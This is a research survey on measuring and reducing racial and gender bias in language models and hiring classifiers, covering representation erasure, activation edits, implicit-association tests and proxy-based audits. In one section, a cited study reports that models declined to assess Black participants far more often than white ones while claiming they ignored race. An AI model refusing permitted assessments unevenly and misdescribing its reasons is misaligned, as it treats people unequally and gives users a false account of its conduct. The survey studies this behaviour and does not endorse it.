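Singular value decomposition again ranks the directions in $x$, this time by how strongly they vary with the self-descriptions. If $U_{1:k}$ contains the top $k$ directions as columns, the erased representation is

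$$\hat{x}=(I-U_{1:k}U_{1:k}^{\top})\,x,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves $x$ unchanged. Once the developer has computed $U$, the same formula works for any new text, so H-SAL needs no self-description from the people the model later scores. And because $h$ is a long list of numbers, H-SAL can find many more directions than SAL.

H-SAL depends on the self-descriptions revealing the same aspects of identity as the texts the model scores. Shao and colleagues show mathematically when this has to be the case. Suppose a feature of the texts has a correlation of $r$ with a feature of the self-descriptions, which in turn has a correlation of $s$ with country. If none of the correlations is negative, the text feature's correlation with country is at least

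$$rs-\sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)}.$$

This is 0.62 if $r$ and $s$ are both 0.9, but slightly below zero if both are 0.7, in which case there is no guarantee. Real correlations may well be too weak to provide one, so the support for H-SAL comes mainly from experiments.

H-SAL also removes whatever else the two texts have in common. One self-description in the data mentions a job as a director of information technology, and another mentions a degree in linguistics. These facts may hint at where the writers live, but they also suggest that they know their subjects.

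### The Stack Exchange experiment

Shao and colleagues tested H-SAL on four communities of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on each other's answers. The communities were StackOverflow (programming), Mathematics, SuperUser (computing) and English. The task was to predict from a question's title and an answer's text whether the answer was "helpful", which they defined as having a score that had reached a threshold of two or three.

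Shao and colleagues took the representations from BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B without fine-tuning any of them. A simple classifier made the prediction from each representation. No user's answers appeared in both the training and test data. They measured gaps by country, gender, groups of similar display names, and two kinds of status on the site, reputation and engagement. They inferred country from users' stated locations, and gender by matching display names to a list of British baby names.

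The self-descriptions contained information about identity. On StackOverflow, a program given only their representations predicted gender correctly for 73% to 74% of answers, where chance is 50%. It predicted country correctly for 51% to 61%, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common of the five countries.

Shao and colleagues compared H-SAL with SAL, with no erasure, and with a control that removed 50 random directions. H-SAL also removed 50 directions, while SAL removed one per group. The TPR-gap here is twice the standard deviation of the groups' true positive rates, combined over helpful and unhelpful answers. For two groups, this is the ordinary difference between them. These are the averages over the three models, in percentage points:

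| Attribute and community | No erasure | Random | SAL | H-SAL | Accuracy without erasure and with H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, StackOverflow | 11.5 | 10.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 67.4%, 65.1% |
| Country, Mathematics | 9.7 | 9.3 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 61.0%, 57.1% |
| Country, SuperUser | 7.0 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 63.4%, 62.5% |
| Country, English | 10.1 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 59.3%, 57.8% |
| Gender, StackOverflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 56.7%, 54.3% |
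| Gender, Mathematics | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 54.7%, 53.3% |
| Gender, SuperUser | 11.6 | 10.7 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 58.8%, 58.1% |
| Gender, English | 9.9 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 54.3%, 52.4% |

On StackOverflow, H-SAL removed an average of more than four-fifths of the country gap without any country labels, and at least three-quarters in each of the three models. It also did better than SAL on display names in every community and about as well on reputation. H-SAL handled all of these attributes with a single erasure, whereas SAL needs a separate one for each.

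In the English community, the country gap shrank slightly on average. It fell from 13.0 to 6.3 points in BERT but rose from 6.5 to 10.9 in Llama.

We can learn little from the gender results. StackOverflow had almost no gap to remove, and the classifiers were only slightly better than chance in all four communities. SuperUser's test data contained only 376 answers, so the true gap before erasure, estimated at 11.6 points, could plausibly have been between about 5 and 22 points.

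### Whether self-descriptions work better than labels

H-SAL's advantage over SAL in these results could come from better directions or simply from removing more of them. For country, SAL removes five directions, so the fairest comparison is with H-SAL at five. Shao and colleagues also compared the two methods at 50:

| Country gap | SAL, 5 directions | H-SAL, 5 directions | SAL, 50 directions | H-SAL, 50 directions |
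|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackOverflow | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Mathematics | 7.1 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| SuperUser | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| English | 9.8 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 9.4 |

When both methods used five directions, H-SAL's lead on StackOverflow nearly disappeared, and SAL did better on Mathematics and SuperUser. SAL was also more accurate on StackOverflow, at 66.8% compared with 65.7%. The self-descriptions therefore do not seem to give better directions than the labels, but they give more of them, which helped considerably on StackOverflow and Mathematics.

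The comparison at 50 directions is not entirely fair to SAL. Country labels identify only five directions, so the other 45 are arbitrary, and Shao and colleagues say that SAL is not meant to work this way. The gender figures at this setting are weak evidence for either method. For gender, 48 of the 50 directions are arbitrary, yet SAL left much smaller gaps than H-SAL on SuperUser (4.8 points compared with 10.4) and English (5.4 compared with 9.5). SAL also raised accuracy on StackOverflow from 56.7% to 65.8%, which is hard to explain as the removal of bias.

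Some of H-SAL's reductions in the gap may also come from making the classifier less accurate, since a classifier that guessed at random would have no gap. Half of the answers in each test were helpful, so chance is 50%. On Mathematics, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.1%, which means the classifier lost about a third of its advantage over chance. The random control does not rule out this explanation, because removing random directions hardly affected accuracy. On StackOverflow, the loss of accuracy was much smaller relative to the reduction in the gap, so the explanation is less plausible there.

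As in most of these tests, the gaps are calculated on the assumption that the recorded labels are correct. If voters favour answers from people with high reputations, or from people who write like Americans, a model that predicts their votes accurately will reproduce that preference.

An employer could try H-SAL with the personal statements in old applications. But these statements often describe skills that also appear on résumés, so H-SAL might remove much of what the employer needs to judge applicants. Shao and colleagues tested only Stack Exchange answers. Researchers have also edited directions for race and gender inside chat models, but they chose those directions differently.

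### Training on guessed groups

A more direct substitute for group labels is to guess each person's group and give the guesses to a method that normally needs labels. Islam, Chen and Cai (2024), in *Fairness without Demographics through Shared Latent Space-Based Debiasing*, do this by borrowing labels from another dataset. They used tables of facts about people rather than free text. Their method has three stages:

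1. It converts both datasets into similar representations and trains a program to predict group from them, using the dataset that has labels.
2. It applies this program to the dataset without labels, treats the more confident half of the guesses as correct, and trains the program further on them.
3. It trains the model that will make the decisions while a second model tries to recover the guessed group from its outputs. The decision model learns to be accurate and to make the second model fail.

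On Adult, the income dataset, the method reduced the gap in selection rates between men and women from 16.4 to 7.8 percentage points. Accuracy, averaged over people with high and low incomes, fell from 77.3% to 70.0%. A variant that had the true sex of only 1% of the people in the training data reduced the gap less, to 10.3 points, but kept accuracy at 76.3%.

The borrowed labels for Adult came from another income dataset. When Islam and colleagues instead used Adult to guess race in the COMPAS reoffending records, the gap fell only from 23.5 to 22.1 points. An employer would need a labelled dataset that resembles its own applicants.

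In *Practical Bias Mitigation through Proxy Sensitive Attribute Label Generation*, Chaudhari, Pandey and colleagues (2023) sort people's records into two clusters instead of borrowing labels. They treat one cluster as the favoured group and the other as the unfavoured group. They report that standard debiasing methods worked about as well on the Adult dataset with these clusters as with people's recorded sex. But nothing in the procedure makes the clusters correspond to sex rather than age or marital status, and Chaudhari and colleagues tested it on only one dataset. Islam and colleagues note that how well such clusters match real groups varies greatly with the data.

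### Which of these methods are neutral

None of these methods has to receive anyone's race or sex when the finished model is in use, and all of them exist to reduce differences between groups. They differ at the places in between:

| Method | What the developer has for each training example | How the design refers to identity | How the developer chooses settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual augmentation | The text | Lists of words for each group | By how evenly the text mentions the groups |
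| DAFair | The text | Sentences that name each group | By accuracy |
| H-SAL | The text and its author's self-description | It names no group | By accuracy, or by where the strength of the directions drops |
| Islam and colleagues' method | The person's record and a guess at their group | The developer chooses which attribute to guess | By accuracy |

Counterfactual augmentation and DAFair don't use demographic labels in training, but their design is not identity-blind, because a developer has to decide that sex matters and define the groups. Neither method requires knowing or guessing any particular person's sex, so the legal objection to them is fairly weak.

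By contrast, H-SAL doesn't require anyone to name a group, but it uses self-descriptions in which people often state their identity outright. A description such as "I am a mother of two from Lagos" reveals more than a ticked box would. H-SAL reduces gaps between groups because the representation of this text can provide much of the same information as a group label. A developer who chose H-SAL to avoid holding sensitive data would still have to collect and process these descriptions.

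The experiments also relied more on group labels than the method does. Shao and colleagues used 50 directions for their main results because that number reduced the gaps most, and they needed group labels to measure the gaps. A developer without labels could choose the number based on accuracy but would not know how much bias remained.

Inferring people's groups is the hardest of these methods to call neutral. The developer assigns a race or sex to each person in the training data and changes the model because of it, which may be the kind of classification the law restricts. Inferring these labels instead of asking people for them mainly makes them less accurate.

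Defenders can reply that the model does not treat anyone by group when it is used. *What's in a Name?* makes the same point about its own method, which needs names only during training. The reply is correct but incomplete. Two applicants with identical résumés would get identical scores, which satisfies anti-classification.

The reply is most convincing for name swaps, which only teach the model to ignore a name. It is less convincing for methods that push the groups' average scores together, because they can change which qualifications count. Training on guessed groups also has the problem that Lipton and colleagues found with real labels. A woman could lose her place if her record looks like a man's, and the developer's program would probably have guessed that she was a man.

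## Experiments on whether a model should represent identity less or more

Erasure is based on the assumption that a model will treat people more equally if its representations contain less information about their race or sex. More information could also help, because a model may avoid giving a racist answer only when it represents the question as being about race. Two experiments seem to support opposite approaches. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, reduced hiring gaps by neutralising race and gender in models' internal representations. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, reduced a racial bias by making a model represent race more strongly.

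### Anti-bias prompts in realistic hiring tests

The easiest way to make a chat model ignore identity is to tell it to. Karvonen and Marks tested four such instructions, ranging from a one-line reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of principles. Two included explicit warnings against favouring disadvantaged groups. The models decided whether to interview applicants for IT jobs, using more than 100 real résumés to which the researchers had added names and pronouns.

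When the prompt contained little else, the instructions kept interview rates for Black and White applicants within about two percentage points of each other. The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The racial gap in Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, rose from 2 points to nearly 12. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. These are averages over the four instructions, and the gap under a single instruction reached 15 points.

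The gaps favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The language about diversity on Meta's page might have explained this, but the three commercial models showed similar gaps after the researchers deleted that language.

Asking a model to give brief reasons before deciding reduced bias only in some conditions. Gemini's average racial gap fell from 8.4 points to 0.1, but it was 7.4 when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the reasons, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the applicant's apparent identity.

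*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found the same weakness in a Japanese setting. Five models favoured women even when told to disregard the applicant's name and gender. Deleting the name removed nearly all the advantage, because the name was the main clue to gender.

### How the edit neutralises race and gender

Karvonen and Marks therefore changed the models' internal calculations. Their method is a form of erasure, like SAL, and works as follows at each layer of the model:

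1. Collect texts that differ in the race or gender of the person described. The researchers used synthetic descriptions of people facing decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters, so they knew which group each text represented.
2. Average the model's representations of the texts for each group. Call the two averages $r_+$ and $r_-$.
3. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, $\sigma$, so that the most variable numbers do not dominate. Then rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, $u$, along which the groups differ.
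4. Find the midpoint between the two averages along that direction:

$$b=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_+\cdot u+r_-\cdot u).$$

5. When the model processes a real résumé, shift its representation $v$ to that midpoint:

$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u.$$

After the shift, $v'\cdot u=b$ for every applicant. Suppose the average value along the race direction is 3 for White applicants and 1 for Black applicants. The midpoint is 2, so the edit moves résumés at 2.6 and 0.9 to 2, without changing anything perpendicular to the direction. SAL would set both values to zero. When Karvonen and Marks tried that, two of Google's Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers, possibly because zero was far from the values they normally compute.

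The edit happens while the model is in use, without retraining, and the employer doesn't need to know any applicant's group. But the method is not identity-blind in its design, because finding the directions required labelled examples of invented people, and the developer had to name race and gender as the things to neutralise.

### What the edit did to interview rates

With Meta's company details in the prompt, the average interview rates under the four instructions were as follows. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning.

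| Model | White and Black applicants before the edit | White and Black applicants after the edit | MMLU score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9%, 45.5% | 33.2%, 32.7% | 79.9%, 79.8% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3%, 58.6% | 66.9%, 67.1% | 73.2%, 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2%, 85.1% | 86.5%, 86.9% | 77.3%, 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5%, 80.7% | 79.5%, 79.1% | 75.7%, 75.2% |

The edit nearly closed the racial gap in all four models. Average gaps by race or gender stayed below 2.5 points in every realistic test, but the gap under one instruction reached 5.4 points.

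The models reached equality in different ways. In Mistral, the edit removed the Black applicants' advantage and hardly affected White applicants. In Gemma-3 12B, it raised both groups well above either group's earlier rate. An edit that removed only the response to race should have left the overall rate roughly between the two earlier ones. Gemma-3 12B also lost the most on MMLU, so the edit probably disturbed other information too. Measuring only the gap between groups would miss the higher rate, which would matter to an employer who needs a short list of candidates.

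Karvonen and Marks also tested whether the edit works when identity is only implied. They removed names and added a line saying the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, implied a Black applicant, and Georgetown and Emory a White one. Gemma-3 12B and Mistral both favoured the historically Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points. After the edit, Gemma favoured Georgetown and Emory by 2.2 points and Mistral favoured them by 1.0.

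A college can suggest prestige or region as well as race. But the researchers had found the race direction in synthetic texts unrelated to these colleges, and neutralising it removed most of the gap. This is fairly good evidence that the models were responding to race. It also goes beyond the hiring audits that showed only that models could infer a group and that their decisions differed. The paper also describes an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, which reduced racial bias in two small models by about half but worked poorly on new prompts.

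The experiment doesn't show whether the edited models chose better applicants, because nobody knew which applicants could do the job. Like most of the hiring audits, it used general-purpose models, so it doesn't show how the edit would affect a model fine-tuned on biased hiring records. Such a model might penalise a club or a dialect directly.

### Explicit and implicit bias before and after alignment training

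A model that rejects racist statements can still link race with negative words in an indirect test. Psychologists call the first kind of response explicit and the second implicit. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted a test of people's implicit associations. They gave a model a list of words and told it to write one of two labels, such as "black" or "white", after each. On questions designed to reveal explicit stereotypes, GPT-4 correctly replied that it lacked information 98% of the time. Yet in one word test it put "black" after all eight negative words and "white" after all eight positive ones.

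Sun and colleagues used similar tests to measure the effect of alignment training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after this training. Both versions had the same pretraining, so comparing them shows the effect of alignment training better than comparing different companies' models would.

In the explicit prompts, the researchers asked the model how much it agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". In the implicit prompts, they asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". They closely matched the wording and length of the two kinds of prompt.

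| Llama 3 70B | Before alignment training | After alignment training | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with negative statements about "black" | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Pairing of "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment training nearly eliminated the explicit bias but made the implicit bias much stronger. An auditor who used only the explicit prompts would have recorded a large improvement.

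### Evidence that the aligned model represented "black" as a colour

Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model was treating "black" and "white" as colours, so that the prompt did not trigger what it had learned about racism. When they introduced the words as colours, the 70B model's score was 93.6%, almost the same as the original 91.4%.

They then looked inside the smaller Llama 3 8B. They saved its representations of "black" and "white" from the word-pairing prompts and inserted them into a different prompt, which asked whether a blank referred to race or colour. If the insertion raised the probability of "color" more than that of "race", the saved representation was closer to a colour. Their score is the first change minus the second, averaged over the model's layers:

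| Words in the original prompt | Aligned model | Model before alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", with no explanation | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| "Black" and "white", introduced as colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Names that suggest a race, such as DeShawn and Jake | −0.345 | −0.038 |

In the aligned model, the unexplained words looked just like colours and very different from names, which is strong evidence that this model represented them as colours.

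The evidence that alignment training caused the change is weaker. Sun and colleagues interpret the earlier model's near-zero scores as a sign that it represented both meanings. But its score was also near zero for names, which have no colour meaning, so the test may work badly on a model without alignment training. Their account has some independent support from a second method, in which the models described their own representations in words. The aligned model's descriptions mentioned race 74.4% less often than the earlier model's.

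### Making the model represent race

To test whether this caused the bias, Sun and colleagues saved the 8B model's representations of "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white." They then substituted these for the ones the model computed during the word-pairing test. The share of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and for weapons from 90% to 57.5%. Replacing representations in the early layers reduced the bias most, while replacing them after layer 18 had little effect.

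The researchers also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" were ambiguous and the answer treated them as races. This reduced biased pairings to 42.4%, below the neutral 50%. Adjusting only the early layers also reduced explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5%, and biased answers on BBQ, the set of questions about stereotypes, from 46.5% to 26.4%. Adjusting all layers reduced explicit bias further, to 0.5%, but the model then failed to give a clear answer 16.8% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the early-layer version and 0.7% for the original model.

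The fine-tuning may have taught the model more than what the words mean. In one example, the question is whether white and black people get the same consideration at work, and the answer is that Black and White employees often have different experiences because of disparities in enforcement and corporate bias. A model trained on such answers might avoid negative associations because it has learned to talk about discrimination. Replacing the representations is a cleaner test of awareness, and it removed slightly more than half of the bias, measured as the excess over 50%.

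### Personal names and ambiguous words

The main objection to the finding is that it may reflect how the model handles words like "black" more than how it treats people. When Sun and colleagues used personal names in the pairing test, the aligned 70B model linked Black names with the negative words only 38.5% of the time, so it leaned slightly towards giving those words to White names. A résumé usually contains a name and rarely contains "black" as an unexplained label, so the 91.4% figure is weak evidence of how the model would treat an applicant called DeShawn.

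Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever people could plausibly interpret it as racial. That makes sense for text people will read, since they may absorb a stereotype whichever meaning the model represented. But an association that meets this standard is a weaker reason to expect a résumé scorer to discriminate.

However, ambiguous words do not explain all implicit bias. The eight models that Bai and colleagues tested linked African and Arab names with negative words less strongly than they did "black" and "dark", but the links remained. In a separate task, GPT-4 tended to recommend people with Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arabic names for lower-status jobs and people with Caucasian names for higher-status ones. The models refused only about 20% of such tasks.

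A more recent study, *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), also used terms with no obvious second meaning, such as a colour. It found no bias in seven models when they were asked about transgender people directly, but the models usually paired "transgender" with negative words and "cisgender" with positive ones.

### Whether the two experiments conflict

The experiments changed models' representations in opposite directions, but the models had opposite biases to begin with. In the hiring tests, models inferred applicants' race and then favoured Black applicants. In the word tests, a model represented "black" as a colour and then linked it with bad things.

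Alignment training may have taught models to avoid disadvantaging Black people when the input signals race, and in some settings to overcorrect. That would explain both why neutralising race removes the preference in hiring and why adding race to an ambiguous word reduces the negative association. The 38.5% result for names and the 42.4% result after fine-tuning both suggest a slight overcorrection. This explanation is still a guess, because the experiments used different models and neither team tried its intervention on the other's task. If it is right, making race more prominent in the hiring test should widen the preference for Black applicants.

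Making a model more aware of identity does not always reduce bias. An earlier audit found that telling models which dialect a tweet used made them judge African American English more harshly. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested whether models pair words from a Dutch urban dialect with names that suggest a migration background. On a scale where 0 is unbiased and 1 is the maximum, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80. Explicitly naming the dialect and the ethnic groups moved the larger models' scores closer to 1. Linking a dialect to the people thought to speak it isn't necessarily prejudice, so this is weaker evidence of harm than pairing a group with weapons. Still, the result shows that naming a group can strengthen an association.

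Karvonen and Marks's evidence is more relevant to a résumé scorer because they measured interview decisions. Their edit also fits the principle of anti-classification, while making a scorer more aware of applicants' race would be harder to defend on that principle.

### How well ordinary alignment training removes bias

Developers can use alignment training to reduce bias by teaching a model to judge people on merit and reject stereotypes. This doesn't require recording any real person's race or sex, but the design of the training still singles out those attributes, as it does with name swaps.

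In their hiring audit, Gao and colleagues attribute the shift away from favouring White-sounding names to post-training. The shift appears even among OpenAI's models alone. Their gap was 2.12 points in favour of White-sounding names in 2023 and 0.61 points in favour of Black-sounding names in 2024, and GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant racial or gender gap. Across models, a stronger preference for Black-sounding names tended to go with a stronger preference for women, which would make sense if the same training produced both. But the prompts contained only basic facts about each job, and Karvonen and Marks found that gaps can appear when a prompt describes the employer in more detail.

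Implicit associations have proved more persistent. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on newer models, using the fifteen stereotypes that had produced consistent bias before. For gender and careers, the score is

$$s_{\text{career}}+s_{\text{family}}-1,$$

where $s_{\text{career}}$ is the share of career words that the model gives to a man's name and $s_{\text{family}}$ is the share of family words that it gives to a woman's. A model that assigns six of seven career words and five of seven family words in the stereotyped way scores 0.57. Random choices would average zero. These are the averages over all fifteen stereotypes, with and without a reasoning stage before the answer:

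| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

All four model families showed bias without reasoning, and only two improved much with it. The Claude result is the clearest, because the OpenAI comparison uses two different models. Reasoning reduced the association between race and guilt most, and hardly changed the one between skin tone and negative words. Apsel and Jones suggest that the skin-tone association persisted because "dark" and "light" have common meanings unrelated to people, which fits the colour explanation for Llama 3.

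They also tested neutral words, such as "restore" and "cause", that usually appear near good or bad ones. Reasoning did not weaken those associations. Reasoning therefore seems to help models apply what they have learned about social bias, without making them less reliant on word associations in general.

### When impartiality means ignoring someone

A model can also avoid judging people by race by refusing to judge them at all. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game about two urns of coloured chips. The model had to work out which urn someone had drawn from. Another participant drew a chip from the same urn and reported its colour, and the model had to estimate how likely the report was to be true. An estimate of 50% makes the report useless as evidence, so the researchers counted it as declining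 to assess that participant.

Models declined in 13% of sessions when the prompt did not describe the participant. They declined in 17% when it described a white elementary-school boy and in 77% when it described a Black one, although the evidence was identical. They often justified declining by saying they were not using the participant's race or age. The widest racial gap in any OpenAI or Anthropic model setting was 46% for Black participants versus 9% for white ones.

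When models did assess Black participants, they trusted them slightly more than white ones. An audit that left out the declined cases would therefore have found a small advantage for Black participants. If $\pi$ is the share of cases that a model declines and $d$ is its average trust in the rest, its overall trust is

$$(1-\pi)\,d+\tfrac{1}{2}\pi.$$

If a model trusts both groups at 70% when it assesses them, its overall trust with the widest pair of rates would be about 61% for Black participants and 68% for white participants.

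Instructions made the problem worse. A warning that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled the rate of declining. Models told to treat the descriptions as irrelevant declined most participants, including those with no description. Arnold and colleagues had more success when they ran twelve rounds, scored the model's trust and revealed after each round whether the report had been true. In four of the five model settings tested this way, the racial gap in trust fell below 0.02 by the last rounds. Employers would find this harder to do because they rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed.

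### Difference awareness

Alignment training can also make a model deny real differences between groups. Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognise such differences "difference awareness". Each of their eight question sets contains 1,000 questions on which the right answer distinguishes between two groups and 1,000 on which it treats them alike. Difference awareness is the share of the first kind that a model gets right. A second score, contextual awareness, is

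$$\frac{\text{correct distinctions}}{\text{correct distinctions}+\text{distinctions where the groups should be treated alike}}.$$

Suppose a model correctly distinguishes the groups on 600 of the 1,000 questions where it should, and wrongly distinguishes them on 200 questions where it should not. It scores 0.6 on difference awareness and 0.75 on the second measure, the share of its distinctions that are correct (600 of 800). A model that always treats groups alike scores zero on difference awareness.

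Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on standard fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on these measures. Across ten models, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Prompts that told models to be unbiased nearly always lowered difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would deny it after such a prompt. Prompts that encouraged distinctions led models to draw them even where they shouldn't.

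Some of the answers scored as correct are disputed. In one set of questions, the correct answer is to make a greater effort to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented. Someone who believes in equal treatment would reject that answer, so a low score on those questions may reflect a different principle. The factual questions are better evidence that identity-blindness can make a model wrong.

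Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can recognize when to treat groups differently but default to treating them alike because it is simpler. They told ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, to decide whether a question called for different treatment before answering it. This gave the best difference-awareness score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

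The improvement may come partly from models distinguishing between groups whether or not the question calls for it. Half of the questions called for equal treatment, but in the first step Llama 3 8B labeled at least 98.9% of the questions in every set as calling for different treatment. GPT-5.6 Luna gave that label to 96.7% of the questions about recruitment but only 10.6% of those about cultural appropriation. In two of the four question sets, giving models the correct answer to the first step hardly improved their final answers. The two-step prompt therefore makes models more likely to distinguish between groups, but they don't reliably do so in the right cases.

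## Measuring bias without identity data, and what deployed systems show

In the experiments described so far, researchers could tell whether bias had changed because they knew, or had decided, which group each person belonged to. A developer who is identity-blind at every stage, including evaluation, cannot tell. When Orgad and Belinkov trained BERT on biographies with BLIND, accuracy fell by almost four points and the gender gap stayed about the same. Without gender labels, they would have seen only the loss of accuracy.

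### Why proxies cannot settle the size of a gap

A developer without group labels may still know something about applicants' groups, for example from census figures for their postcodes. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) works out how much this can reveal about bias. It considers one dataset with decisions and proxies, such as postcodes, and another with proxies and groups. Individuals can't be matched across the two.

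Suppose an employer receives 100 applications from each of two postcodes, and the census describes the applicants correctly:

| Postcode | White applicants | Black applicants | Applicants advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| South | 20 | 80 | 20 |

All 60 successful applicants could be white, meaning the employer advanced 60% of white applicants and no Black ones. Or 40 of them could be Black, 20 from each postcode, meaning it advanced 40% of Black applicants and 20% of white ones. The true gap could be anything from 60 points in favour of white applicants to 20 points in favour of Black applicants. More applications of the same kind would not narrow this range, because the race of those advanced within each postcode would still be unknown.

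Statisticians call such a quantity unidentifiable. Kallus and colleagues prove that gaps in selection rates and in true positive rates are both unidentifiable unless the proxies perfectly predict either people's groups or their outcomes. But the range itself can be calculated. If a share $g$ of a postcode's applicants belong to a group and the employer advances a share $s$ of all its applicants, the share who belong to the group and advance lies between

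$$\max(0,\;g+s-1)\quad\text{and}\quad\min(g,\;s).$$

Adding up these limits over all postcodes gives the tightest possible bounds on the gap between two groups. Better proxies narrow the bounds. If each postcode were 95% one group, the same 40 and 20 successes would imply a gap of 10 to 30 points in favour of white applicants, which is enough to establish that a gap exists.

Kallus and colleagues used county and income as proxies for race to estimate bounds on racial gaps in approval rates across 14,903 American mortgage applications. The applicants had reported their race, so the researchers could compare the bounds with the true gaps. The bounds contained the true gaps but were wide and always included zero. Stronger proxies worked better. For a program that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, patients' genetic variants were informative enough to show that it was less likely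 to correctly recommend a high dose for Asian patients than for others.

An analyst can get a single figure by assuming that decisions within a postcode don't depend on group. In the example, this gives a gap of 12 points. But the assumption rules out discrimination between people in the same postcode, which may be what the analyst wants to find.

### Groups inferred from names and addresses

American regulators and companies often guess people's race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts from the racial breakdown of people with a given surname, then uses Bayes' rule to adjust for where the person lives. For two groups, the odds are

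$$\frac{P(\text{Black}\mid\text{surname, area})}{P(\text{white}\mid\text{surname, area})}=\frac{P(\text{Black}\mid\text{surname})}{P(\text{white}\mid\text{surname})}\times\frac{P(\text{area}\mid\text{Black})}{P(\text{area}\mid\text{white})}.$$

If people with a particular surname are equally likely to be Black or white, and a Black person is twice as likely as a white person to live in a particular area, then the odds that someone with that surname living there is Black are 2 to 1, a probability of two-thirds (ignoring other groups). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used this method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), in an investigation that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

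*STRATA* (2025) gives BISG's overall error rate as 15.1% among Florida voters. The errors are uneven, since BISG often labels minority residents of affluent neighbourhoods as white.

Even random errors shrink a measured gap, because they mix the groups together. Suppose an employer advances 40% of white applicants and 24% of Black ones. Of the people a program labels white, 90% are white and 10% are Black. Of those it labels Black, 75% are Black and 25% are white. If the errors are otherwise unrelated to the employer's decisions, the measured selection rates are

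$$0.9\times40\%+0.1\times24\%=38.4\%\quad\text{and}\quad0.75\times24\%+0.25\times40\%=28\%.$$

The measured gap is 10.4 points instead of 16. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by a factor, which is the sum of the two shares of correct labels minus one. Here that factor is $0.9+0.75-1$, or 65%.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured this effect among 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, who state their race when they register. A version of BISG that also uses first names was right about 73.9% of the people it labelled Black, and it found about 65% of the Black voters. The researchers matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same postcode. These are the extra monthly premiums compared with white voters:

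| Group | Using reported race | What random mislabelling would leave | Using inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |

Inferred race made the gap for Black voters look larger because the program uses addresses, and premiums also depend on where people live. The program is more likely to label a white person Black in a mostly Black area, and a Black person white in a mostly white area, so the gap measured with its labels partly reflects differences between areas rather than people. After Xin and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still $2.27 with inferred race and $1.74 with reported race. The problem may be smaller for a résumé scorer that never receives addresses.

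The measured gap also depends on how an analyst uses the probabilities. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) found that assigning each person to a group whenever their probability passes a threshold generally overstates gaps, while counting each person fractionally tends to understate them. In the postcode example, labelling everyone in the north white and everyone in the south Black gives a gap of 20 points. Counting each northerner as 80% white and 20% Black, and each southerner the other way round, gives a gap of 12.

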